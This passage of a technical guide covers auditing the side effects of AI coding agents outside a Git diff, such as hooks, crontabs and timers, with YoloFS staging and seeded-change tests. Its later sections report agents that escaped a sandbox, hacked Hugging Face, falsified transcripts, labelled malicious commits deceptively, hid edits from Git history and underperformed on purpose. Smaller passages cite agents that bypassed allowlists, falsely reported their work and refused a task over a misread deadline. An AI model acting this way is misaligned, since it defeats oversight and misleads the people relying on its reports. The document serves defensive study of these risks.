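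A manifest lists every file in `.git` with its type, mode and hash. The recorder makes one before the task and another afterward, and keeps both where the agent can't write. Neither step blocks the agent's work. GitLab's advisory on a flaw in Claude Code before version 1.0.105 recommends a simple manual version of the first step, inspecting `.git/config` before starting the agent.

The main difficulty is noise, because a summary of the raw list of changes would consist almost entirely of Git's internal updates. A single commit adds several objects and changes the index, a branch and its reflogs. When Git repacks its storage, thousands of object files can disappear without any loss of content. `git status` can rewrite the index just to save new timestamps, unless the recorder runs it with `--no-optional-locks`.

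The recorder can reduce the noise by comparing what the files mean:

- For the configuration, it compares keys and values, and masks any access token in a server's address.
- For hooks, it reports files that are new, missing, renamed, edited or newly executable.
- For the index, it compares entries and flags instead of the file's hash.
- For branches, tags, stashes and replacement refs, it compares names and IDs.

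It also has to look outside `.git`, since `core.hooksPath` can name another directory and the user's global configuration is in the home directory. For the logging upgrade, the comparison would support this description:

> The agent added an executable hook, `.git/hooks/pre-commit`, which Git will run before each commit in this copy of the repository. The local settings, index flags, stashes and replacement refs are the same as before the task.

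Like a diff, the manifests compare only two states, so they miss a setting that the agent added and later removed, even if Git ran the program named in that setting before its removal. Detecting such a setting requires a log of writes to `.git` during the task, or the staging filesystem that Zhong and colleagues propose.

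## Scheduled jobs and other state outside the repository

In the logging upgrade, a manifest of `.git` includes the new hook but not the crontab entry that runs `rotate-logs.sh` every night. That entry is out-of-repository state, meaning anything outside the project directory that a task can change and that remains after the command finishes.

### Where a task can leave changes

| Kind of state | Example of a change | How to examine it |
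|---|---|---|
| System and user files | A new line in `/etc/hosts` | Compare hashes of chosen directories |
| Shell startup files | A new command in `~/.zshrc` | Compare with a saved copy |
| Global packages | A different compiler version | `npm list -g`, `pip list` or the system package manager |
| Running processes | A test server that still occupies a port | `ps -ef` and, on Linux, `ss -ltnp` |
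| Databases | A deleted column | Compare table definitions and row counts |
| Remote services | A new access key | The service's own audit log |
| Agents' settings and memory | A command that no longer needs approval | Compare with saved copies |
| Scheduled jobs | A nightly script | The scheduler's own list |

The public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include several changes outside the repository. A Cursor agent used `echo` to change a user's `.zshrc`, bypassing a list of allowed commands that the user had meant to limit to read-only commands. Cline, another coding agent, corrupted its own settings file while installing a connection to an outside tool, then deleted the file, deleting the user's saved access tokens along with it. Claude Code installed software on remote servers without the approval that its saved rules required.

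Such changes often take effect in later, unrelated work. A line in a shell startup file runs whenever the user opens a terminal. A wrong note in an agent's memory (text it saves for future sessions) can mislead it in another project. A server the agent left running may still use the old code after the files change, so tests against it give outdated results.

### Where schedulers keep their entries

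| Scheduler | Location of the entries | How to list them |
|---|---|---|
| cron, for each user | `/var/spool/cron/crontabs` on Debian | `crontab -l`, or `crontab -u <user> -l` for another user |
| cron, system-wide | `/etc/crontab`, `/etc/cron.d` and directories such as `/etc/cron.daily` | Read the files |
| systemd timers | `/etc/systemd/system`, `~/.config/systemd/user` and package directories | `systemctl list-timers --all`, then again with `--user` |
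| launchd on macOS | `LaunchAgents` in `~/Library` and `/Library`, and `/Library/LaunchDaemons` | `launchctl list`, with `sudo` for system jobs |
| Windows Task Scheduler | `C:\Windows\System32\Tasks` and the registry | `schtasks /query /fo LIST /v` or `Get-ScheduledTask` |
| Claude Code routines | The user's cloud account | The Routines page on the web or in the desktop app |
| GitHub Actions | `.github/workflows` in the repository | Search the files for a `schedule` trigger |

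The paths vary between systems. Debian's *CRONTAB(1)* gives the directory in the table, while CheriBSD's *CRONTAB(1)* gives `/var/cron/tabs`. `crontab -l` works on both but prints only one user's jobs, so a recorder that runs it under the developer's account misses a job that the agent added for root. On Debian systems with systemd-cron, which replaces cron and converts crontab entries into systemd timers, `crontab -s` lists every user who has a crontab, according to Debian.

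A systemd timer needs a timer file, which holds the schedule, and a service file, which holds the command. The two share a name by default, but according to *systemd.timer(5)*, the `Unit=` setting can select a different service. A summarizer has to read both files, because an agent that edits only the service file can change the command an existing timer runs without changing the list of timers. Linux Audit recommends `systemctl cat` for printing a timer's contents and location, and the command also works for services.

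The summarizer should also take the schedule from the file's settings rather than its description line. In the example timer in SUSE's *Working with systemd Timers*, the description mentions a run five minutes after boot and another every 24 hours, but omits a 10:00 weekday run that appears in the settings. The guide also distinguishes starting a timer, which activates it for the current session only, from enabling it, which makes it return after a reboot. "Added a timer" could describe either case, or a timer that the agent wrote but never activated.

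On macOS, each launchd job has its own property list, a structured settings file. `launchctl list` prints the names of loaded jobs but not their schedules, so a recorder has to save the property lists too. On Windows, the verbose `schtasks` output includes the command and the next run time, but an ordinary account may not see every task.

Hosted schedulers store their entries on someone else's servers. Anthropic's cloud routines, for example, run even when the user's computer is off, and no inspection of that computer will find them. According to Anthropic, they run without approval prompts and can use shell commands and any connected services the user includes. Claude Code also has two kinds of local scheduled task. Desktop tasks can directly access the user's files, but Anthropic says they start only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Tasks created within a session stop when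 it ends, but Anthropic says resuming the session restores most of those that have not expired.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, is an exception among hosted schedulers because it keeps its schedules in tracked files, so a Git diff shows a new schedule in full. GitHub runs scheduled workflows only from the default branch, so the job becomes active when someone merges the change into that branch.

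### The description comes before the job

Suppose the agent finishes the logging upgrade at 4 p.m. and the summarizer writes its description a minute later. At 2 a.m., `rotate-logs.sh` compresses the day's log and deletes old ones. No record made that afternoon can include those deletions, however much it captures, because they have not happened yet. A description can therefore cover every effect so far and still omit the one that matters most to the user.

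The tool can still describe the crontab entry. A useful description includes the command, the account that runs it, the schedule and the next run time. "Added a crontab entry" is too generic, because it would also fit a job that deletes the whole log directory.

Even a specific description covers only what the job would do now. At two in the morning, cron runs whatever the script contains at that point, so a colleague who checks out an older branch in the same directory changes the job without touching the crontab. Reverting the upgrade would leave the crontab entry in place, but Git would remove the script's executable bit, so cron would fail to run it every night. A recorder can save the script's hash with the crontab entry and report when the script no longer matches it.

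The time of the next run can also be uncertain. Linux Audit's example timer, `man-db.timer`, runs daily with a random delay of up to 12 hours, so the job can start at almost any time between midnight and noon. Because the timer sets `Persistent=true`, systemd also makes up for a run missed while the machine was off. If a timer's only setting is "five minutes after boot" and the machine has been running for an hour, systemd runs the service as soon as someone starts the timer. Claude Code shifts its scheduled tasks so that they don't all call Anthropic's servers at the same time. According to Anthropic, most recurring tasks run late and some one-time tasks run slightly early, but recent versions display the next run time when the agent creates a task.

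A test run narrows the gap. Someone can run the script on a copy of the data and record what it changes. But if the script deletes logs older than 30 days and the service is a week old, the test will show no deletions. The more reliable check is a second change record made around the first real run, with a short description of its own. Until then, the description should state that the effect is still to come:

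> `rotate-logs.sh` will run every night at 2:00 under the account `ana`, starting tonight. It compresses the current log and deletes logs older than 30 days. It has not run yet, and reverting this change will not remove the job.

### Harm outside the project in public reports

The best available evidence on agents' effects outside the repository comes from the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 agent programs and exclude duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

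They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated exploits and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. The figures below use only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row excludes reports in which the answer was unknown:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the harm reach outside the project? | 42% did: system files 15%, user files 14%, secrets 13% |
| How did the agent react? | 68% carried on unaware, 21% recognized the harm and apologized, 11% gave a false account |
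| When did the user notice? | 83% immediately, 10% later, 8% not at all |
| Could the user recover? | 31% easily, 29% with substantial effort, 40% only partly or not at all |

In one of the false accounts, an agent claimed to have fixed all 15 bugs in a document while making up data. Another agent invented recovery steps.

The 42% is not the share of changes that a Git diff misses. It includes many leaks of secrets, in which the agent read a file and may have changed nothing, and it leaves out harm to ignored files inside the project, which a diff also misses. An AI agent helped label the reports, though the researchers first labeled 100 by hand and reviewed its output.

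Self-selection is a larger problem, since users can't report a leftover timer they never noticed, and few people would open a GitHub issue about one that does no visible damage. None of Zhong and colleagues' one-line summaries of the 290 reports mentions a scheduled job, but that doesn't show that agents rarely leave jobs behind.

### How YoloFS stages and describes changes

An approval prompt for `python3 setup.py` shows the command but not the files it will alter. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the real files, to supply that information. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, it covers the entire root filesystem, so it treats a write to `/etc` or the home directory like one inside the project.

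YoloFS stages changes, which means that it holds them back until the user accepts them:

1. When the agent opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies it into a separate store, and the agent edits the copy. New files also go into the store.
2. An override tree in memory maps each changed path to a staged file, to another place in the base filesystem after a rename, or to nothing after a deletion.
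3. Each update of the tree adds a record to an append-only journal. S stands for a staged file, D for a deletion and R for a rename.
4. For the final review, a separate program replays the journal to rebuild the tree and compares each path with the base filesystem. It then lists the files that the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed.
5. The user commits the changes, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent cannot commit or discard the session itself.

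In the paper's example of replay, an agent empties file `x`, deletes file `y` and renames `x` to `y`. The journal contains an S, a D and an R record, but the review shows only the net result, that `x` is gone and `y` has changed. A reader would not learn from this line that the agent had deleted the original `y`.

YoloFS keeps that detail in its summaries of individual commands. By default it adds a marker to the journal after every command, so the records between two markers belong to one command. Each record also includes what the path held before, so YoloFS can tell a new file from an edited one without replaying the whole session. It prints lines such as "Created: main.o" for the agent. If the agent sees an unwanted effect, it can "travel" back to an earlier marker. YoloFS keeps the abandoned part of the journal, so the user can still examine the mistake.

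Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS can stop a command at a path the user hasn't yet allowed or denied and ask for a decision. The journal also records the request and the answer, which no diff contains, and the review lists blocked reads next to the changed files.

The paper does not explain how YoloFS records or displays a change that affects only a file's permission bits, owner or extended attributes. Its tests of "metadata operations" measure the speed of actions such as renaming and deleting. The benchmark's checker compares files' final permissions with the expected ones, but that check is separate from what a user sees in the review. Before relying on YoloFS for a change like the one to `rotate-logs.sh`, a team should test it with a harmless `chmod`.

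### Eleven commands with hidden side effects

To test whether these summaries help, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command also does damage. For instance, a formatter deletes documentation, and a packaging command deletes the source code. Three tasks used a single readable script, five hid the damage behind two or more layers of scripts, and three used compiled programs without source code. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines, which made it easier for an agent to check for harmful effects before running the command.

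The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with and without YoloFS, and compared it with three other agents. They did not tell any agent to look for destructive changes.

| Agent | Result in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Undid the damage in 8, accepted it in 3 |
| Claude Code | Asked the user in 1, did the damage in 10 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 |
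| Copilot | Asked the user in 1, did the damage in 10 |
| Gemini | Did the damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 |

The improvement from none to eight is large for such a simple addition. In one task, a compiled program that was supposed to check code style deleted two files. Claude could not read the program's source, but the summary listed the deletions. Claude found them unusual for such a tool and went back. Codex's questions are harder to score. Zhong and colleagues did not count them as successes because they showed the command but not its effects.

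In the three remaining tasks, the damage looked like part of the work. A deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original directory. An installer overwrote `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults. A configuration repair program reset two settings files. Claude noticed all of these changes and judged them normal, although in the last case it had read both files.

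YoloFS still held the three changes back, and the paper calls them "user-correctable". But no user took part in the review, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would have rejected them. A line such as "Modified: .env" may look as normal to a hurried reader as it did to Claude. The reader can't judge it without knowing that the database address now belongs to the production system.

The experiment supports per-command summaries in general, but all the damage was inside the prepared project folder, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would recognize an unwanted change to a startup file or a crontab. The paper also gives one result for each task and agent, and the models date from early 2026.

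### The cost in routine work

A second experiment used 112 tasks to measure how often the user has to step in. Each task had one operation, such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Some paths were inside the project, some outside it, and others went through a symlink. A program answered the agents' questions and chose "allow" and "don't ask again" wherever it could.

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
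|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Questions per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's permission prompts, and Codex needed equally few. Each YoloFS prompt covers a path, so one answer applies to every command that uses that path. Each Codex prompt covers a command, and the longest command Codex wrote was 330 characters, so a rule for exactly that command would rarely apply again. Because the program approved every prompt, the experiment measures interruptions, not whether people make better decisions.

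Staging also takes little time. In a test on the Linux kernel source code, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary filesystem until the final commit, which took 3.5 seconds more for over 100,000 files.

### What staging cannot hold back

A crontab is a file in the root filesystem, so YoloFS should stage a new entry like any other change. The cron program outside the agent's session reads the base filesystem, so it should not load the entry until the user commits it. Zhong and colleagues did not test this. If YoloFS works as designed, the user can review a nightly job before its first run, which narrows the timing gap. After the commit, cron runs the job outside the session, where YoloFS no longer holds back its effects.

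Staging does not extend to programs that were already running outside the session. If an agent asks a database server to delete a column, the server makes the change in its own files. Similarly, a cloud service makes requested changes in files on another machine. Zhong and colleagues leave databases, web applications and cloud services to other work, but suggest that the same principles of showing effects, making them reversible where possible, and asking before causing irreversible ones may apply there.

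### Listing every store or confining the agent

To keep such changes from going unreported, a recorder can list every store before and after the task, or a sandbox can prevent the agent from writing to most stores.

Listing does not restrict the agent's work. It also captures changes that a background service made on the agent's behalf, if the recorder lists the right store. For scheduled jobs, the recorder saves the output of every relevant command in the scheduler table and the files behind it. It needs permission to see other accounts' jobs.

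Comparing lists of state from before and after a task covers only the stores somebody thought to include. A recorder that checks cron and systemd will miss a routine in a cloud account. Other programs add noise, since an automatic update during the task can install packages and timers. The comparison also misses anything created and removed between the two lists. For example, with `RemainAfterElapse=false`, systemd unloads a one-time timer after its job has finished, so even `systemctl list-timers --all` no longer shows it. The system log can fill this gap if the recorder searches it for services that started during the task. Listing doesn't prevent damage, and it may report the loss of a database only after it has happened.

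Sandboxing an agent limits where it can change state, which leaves far less for the description to cover. According to Docs.rs' *yolop 0.10.0*, the small open-source agent yolop by default lets shell commands write only to the workspace and `/tmp` and denies them network access. Under these defaults, an attempt to edit the crontab would fail, and shell commands could not reach most remote services. The description should still include refused attempts, because a user who expects log rotation needs to know that the job does not exist.

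Sandboxes can block work because package managers write to global directories and programs need settings from the home directory. Ill-fitting sandboxes contributed to 41 of the 290 reports, including cases in which they blocked tests, builds or access to the graphics processor. When a sandbox blocks a command, many agent programs offer to rerun it without the sandbox, and after enough of these prompts, some users turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files it leaves writable.

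A copy-on-write layer is less restrictive, since the agent can write anywhere but changes only a copy. YoloFS and AgentFS, a tool from the database company Turso, both work this way. Turso says AgentFS puts the agent's writes into a database file and leaves the host's files intact. Such a layer collects filesystem changes in one place for the recorder to read, but it does not help with remote services.

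Confinement is the better default because the agent gets a visible error if it tries to change a store the user forgot. With a list alone, the recorder misses changes to that store without warning. Listing is still necessary for the stores that a task has to change. In the logging upgrade, the user could allow the agent to edit one account's crontab and nothing else outside the project, and the recorder would save the output of `crontab -l` before and after. If a task needs a cloud service, the user can issue a credential for that service alone, and the recorder can read the service's audit log for the period of the task.

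## Whether an AI agent could use these gaps to hide harm

Suppose the description of the logging upgrade leaves out the nightly job, and the job later deletes logs that the company needed. A summarizer that reads only a Git diff would have missed the job whatever the agent intended, so the omission alone isn't evidence that the agent meant to hide the job.

### Four causes of the same omission

The simplest cause is accident. The record may not cover the crontab, or the agent may have lost track of a command it ran an hour before writing its report.

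An attacker can also make the agent leave out the job through prompt injection, which means placing instructions to do so in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a package's documentation. Current models resist most such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, states that the model withstood 99.79% of them in an internal test, up from 96.23%. The test covered injected instructions in general, not requests to omit a change.

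In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt at a task, and training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores. If graders prefer short reports with no unresolved issues, an agent can learn to habitually leave out side effects, even if it has no reason to think anyone would object to them.

In deliberate concealment, the agent expects the reader to object and omits the job for that reason.

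| Cause | Evidence for it | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The summarizer's saved input lacks the change, or harmless changes go missing as often as harmful ones | Repeat the task and see whether the omission recurs |
| Injected instructions | The agent read text that asked for the omission | Remove the text and repeat the task |
| Trained habit | The same kind of omission occurs in many unrelated tasks | Compare versions of the model from before and after the training |
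| Deliberate concealment | The agent omits mainly the changes that its reader would reject | Tell the agent that a second record covers the change, and see whether it now reports it |

The last test is not conclusive, because a careless agent may also write a fuller report when it knows that someone will check. Comparing harmful and harmless changes in the same state channel is more informative. The causes can also combine, since training that rewards concealment could produce an agent that conceals deliberately. Usually only the developer can examine the training. According to The Decoder, METR, which evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehavior, but concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

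An agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, can be the most direct evidence of intent. But an agent that reasons about how a grader or monitor will judge its work isn't necessarily hiding anything. OpenAI calls such reasoning "metagaming" and uses "oversight gaming" only when the model also acts on it in a way that undermines what the evaluation was meant to measure.

A chain of thought without such reasoning proves little. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down incriminating information, and was better at controlling what it wrote. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers who examined the model's internal activity regularly found signs of concealment while it was breaking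 rules, even when its written reasoning showed none.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

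OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they shared a server for software packages. One agent found it could create directories there and used their names to ask other agents for help. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

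Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

The agents had worked out the flags without exploiting the intended flaws, and they tried to hide this, mostly from an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain a command or an output that an agent had falsified. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could have missed subtler ones.

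The two reports seem to conflict on whether the tampering reached the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, while OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Both could be true if the monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI counts a log as intact when it correctly stores a false output. Neither report settles this. A summarizer working from an affected transcript could describe a command that never ran.

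The transcripts show that agents often recognized the attack as out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Early press coverage made them seem less aware. In July, Fortune (2026) described an AI that did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Knowing that an action is forbidden is different from hiding it, however, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people. They also found that three to six agents considered alerting a human to the misconduct, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and so kept people uninformed, apparently without planning to.

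The clearest attempts to mislead people were in change descriptions. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labeled it as temporary network diagnostics. Another committed a malicious configuration file as a "standalone metadata test". The bland labels made it less likely that someone would look, but the malicious text was in the changes themselves, so neither agent relied on a gap in the record.

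Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read and summarize transcripts. In one case, its summary did not make clear that a proposed change was malicious and that the agent's label for it, one of those described above, was deceptive. They say the model often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no case in which it lied, but could not rule that out. So even with the full transcript, they could not be certain why a description was wrong. A further test would be to remove the agent's label from the transcript and run the analysis again. If the model then identified the change as malicious, the label had probably misled it the first time.

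OpenAI traced the cheating partly to training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original and copied it. The grader rewarded the result, which reinforced the behavior. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. This is evidence that training taught agents to cheat, but it doesn't show that training rewarded misleading reports to people.

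### The argument for deliberate use

The claim that an agent could deliberately hide harm in one of these gaps rests on five premises:

1. The agent can write to the state channel.
2. The description omits changes there.
3. The agent knows this or can find out.
4. It has a reason to conceal the change.
5. No other check catches the change.

#### Access to the channel

Many coding agents can write anywhere their user can. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports in which the harm often reached outside the project. The Hugging Face agents were able to create their message board with only the permissions for installing packages.

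A sandbox works well for ordinary coding, although it leaves the project directory writable. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server. A team can therefore block most of the channels an agent could use, but rarely all of them.

#### Omission from the description

This premise is strongest for changes the tool doesn't capture, such as changes to hooks when the summarizer receives only a Git diff. It is much weaker for changes that the record includes, because a model's wording can vary from run to run, so an agent couldn't count on the description being vague.

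#### Knowledge of the gap

An agent often cannot see the programs that process its work after it finishes, which is a serious obstacle to exploiting their gaps. However, many exclusion lists are public documents or files in the repository, and an agent can sometimes edit the repository files. The Hugging Face agents looked for this kind of information when they studied the published paper on ExploitGym for clues about the scorer and ran experiments to learn how it worked.

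The same incident shows that such research can go badly wrong. After days of work, hundreds of agents still believed in a check that OpenAI had not set up, and they seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. An agent can learn from a public exclusion list which files a reviewer skips by default, but not whether the team also keeps a container layer or a system-call trace. This ignorance makes concealment more likely to fail, but an agent could still attempt it based on a wrong guess.

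#### A reason to conceal

An agent could have a reason to hide harm without having a long-term plan against people. The attacker behind the xz backdoor had such a plan, but the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to pass their tasks. In Anthropic's testing, Claude Mythos Preview once obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate.

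Most tasks give an agent no reason to hide what it did. A user who asked for log rotation would be glad to read about the nightly job, so the agent gains nothing by leaving it out. Developers also report better behavior in newer models. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Section 4a*, Mythos Preview made far fewer misleading claims about its own actions, and Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals. The developers ran these tests themselves, and OpenAI warns that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the results show.

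AI models may also be getting better at concealing sabotage. Anthropic reported some increase in "sabotage concealment capability" in Claude Opus 4.6 compared with its predecessor, though not enough to affect its deployment assessment. This increase does not show that the model has a motive to cause harm, but it would make such a motive more dangerous if one developed.

#### The absence of other checks

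Large developers have several other checks. Anthropic's risk report for Opus 4.6 lists monitoring of pull requests, automatic monitoring of Claude Code use, and security monitoring. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools. It also has an auto-review system, in which a second model examines risky commands before they run. In preliminary tests on transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

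People also have to act on what a check finds. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to agents using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board's significance. After the evaluations resumed, OpenAI did not detect the new activity until July 19, eight days after the agents first compromised Hugging Face's servers.

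An AI agent could more plausibly use these gaps to hide harm from a developer who works alone and reads only the description and perhaps the diff. A second reviewer helps little if both read the same diff, because neither can see what it omits.

All five premises have to hold for the same change. Multiplying their separate probabilities would be misleading because the premises are related. For example, an agent that is good at learning how reviewers work may also be good at escaping a sandbox. Defenders need to make only one premise false. Teams have much more control over what the agent can reach, what the description covers and which other checks exist than over what the agent knows or wants.

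### The nearest documented case

There appears to be no documented case of an agent choosing a state channel because a summary omitted it.

The nearest case comes from Anthropic's internal testing of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a way to edit files it lacked permission to change, then took further steps to keep those edits out of Git's change history. Attempts to cover up a rule violation occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. This case is strong evidence of concealment from a change record, and a summarizer that relied on the history would have received an incomplete account. But the model interfered with the record of edits it was making anyway, and did not choose those files because the history left them out.

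The Hugging Face message board was also in a place where few people would look for messages. The first agent's reasoning gives a more ordinary explanation for the choice: it could create directories there and had noticed other agents using the same server. About 1.2 million entries from the board also remained in storage, where the investigators later read them.

A single incident will rarely prove that an agent chose a channel because the description missed it, since the channel may also have been the most convenient one. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a controlled experiment. They would give an agent two equally useful channels for a harmless change, tell it that the description covers only one of them, and then swap which one is covered. If the agent repeatedly switched to the uncovered channel, it would probably be choosing that channel because of the gap.

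No case of an agent using these gaps to hide harm has come to light, which may be because agents have simpler options. An agent that writes its own report can leave out a change in any channel or give a false account, as some agents in public reports did. If nobody compares the report with the record, a gap in the record helps a dishonest agent little. The gap becomes more useful once a program checks every hunk of the diff against the description, because the program can easily catch the omission of a recorded change. A team that adds such a check should therefore also expand the range of changes it records.

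## Auditing coverage with seeded changes

A seeded change is a harmless change that someone makes on purpose to see whether the description reports it. It directly tests for omissions that a team could miss even after reading every manual, because manuals have gaps and vendors can alter their default exclusions at any time.

An audit tests each state channel in this way and measures its coverage, which is the share of changes in that channel that the description reports specifically enough to act on.

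### From a list of channels to the stage of each loss

1. List the state channels that a task could change, inside and outside the repository.
2. For each one, design a harmless change with a marker, an unusual string that a program can search for.
3. Make the change in a disposable container or virtual machine, and check that it took effect.
4. Save the output of every stage, including the exact text that the summarizer sends to the language model.
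5. Score the description of the change as specific, generic, count only or absent.
6. Search the saved outputs in order. The first one that lacks the change, or the detail that matters, identifies the stage that lost it.

A list of channels alone can be too coarse, because a tool may record a change made one way and miss the same change made another way. For file contents, Claude Code's checkpoints include an edit by the agent's editing tool but not the same edit by `sed -i`. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes the same problem in security monitoring, where a team may mark an attack technique as covered although its rules detect only some ways of carrying it out. An attacker can create a Windows scheduled task with `schtasks.exe`, PowerShell, an XML definition or a direct registry edit. If a technique has eight known variants and the rules detect two, Feffer reports the coverage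 as 2/8. An audit therefore needs a seed for each way of making a change, as well as for each channel.

The agent should make the seeded change itself, using the route being tested. Anthropic's checkpoints usually omit file edits that the auditor makes by hand, so a missing manual edit isn't evidence of how they handle the agent's own changes.

Some channels, such as permission bits, can't hold a marker. For a permission bit, the marker can go in the file's name, but the search also has to look for the new mode, because a stage can keep the name and drop the mode. Seeded changes should stay harmless even if the cleanup fails. For example, a seeded hook can exit immediately, and a seeded variable in `.env` can have a name that no program reads.

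Some seeds have no effect. For example, `chmod +x` changes nothing on a filesystem that doesn't store the executable bit, so a description that omits it is correct. An auditor who doesn't check whether the seed took effect would count the omission as a miss.

The disposable environment has to resemble the real one in details that are easy to forget, such as the date. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, replayed five past agent failures in throwaway clones of a personal repository. The clones contained old commits, but the agent took the date from the host's clock, so long-past deadlines looked imminent. The repository had a rule to put off nonessential work near a deadline, and the agent declined the task in 7 of 30 runs. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends faking the system clock in such tests.

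### A hypothetical audit of eight channels

Suppose a summarizer takes the output of `git diff HEAD`, removes lockfiles and passes only the hunks to a language model, along with the notices that binary files differ. It then adds Git's count of changed files to the model's text. All results in this table are invented:

| State channel | Seeded change | Runs | Specific | Generic | Count only | Absent | Stage of loss |
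|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | A timeout goes from 5,000 to 5,041 ms | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Wording |
| Symlink targets | `config/kestrel.json` points to another file | 20 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Wording |
| Opaque files | A compressed log gains one line | 20 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 | Rendering |
| Permission bits | `kestrel.sh` becomes executable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Rendering |
| Lockfiles | One package moves to a new version | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Selection |
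| Ignored files | `.env` gains an unused variable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Capture |
| Git's own state | A new hook exits immediately | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Capture |
| Scheduled jobs | A new crontab entry runs a command that does nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Capture |

Coverage is 95% for file contents, 60% for symlink targets and zero for the other six channels. The executable script and the lockfile have the same outcome but need different repairs. Reporting the script requires the summarizer to pass on the diff's header lines, while reporting the lockfile requires a change to the exclusion list. No setting of this summarizer would recover the last three changes, which require a second record.

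Rendering reduced the compressed log's contents to a notice, and in four runs the model then left out the notice as well. Better instructions could get the model to include the notice, but not the new line in the log, which rendering had already removed.

The description was specific in 31 of the 65 runs (48%), but this overall percentage is misleading because it mostly reflects how often the team repeated each seed. If the team had run each of the eight seeds once, the description would probably have been specific for one or two of them.

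A false description needs to be noted separately from a missing or generic one. If the model writes that the timeout went down when it went up, a score based only on whether the description mentions the timeout would count the run as a success.

### How many runs are enough?

One run is enough when a fixed rule decides the outcome. The saved input shows that the model never received the `.env` variable, so more runs would not make it appear in the description. If the model can also read the agent's conversation, one run is not enough, because the model may mention the variable in some runs and not in others.

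Each rule needs its own seed. An exclusion list with separate patterns for `package-lock.json` and for files ending in `.lock` needs two seeds. A size limit needs a test on each side of the threshold. For example, Agent File Tools shortens diffs of more than 20 hunks, so an auditor would test diffs of 20 and 21 hunks. The seed's position in a long diff can also matter, so the auditor should test it in the first file, a middle file and the last file.

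A language model can describe the same input differently each time, so a single success proves little. Suppose it misses a certain kind of change with probability p. The chance that it reports the change in n independent runs without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Runs without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
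|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After 20 successes in a row, the true miss rate may well be near zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 10%. If one of the 20 runs is a miss, as with the timeout in the hypothetical audit, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 22%.

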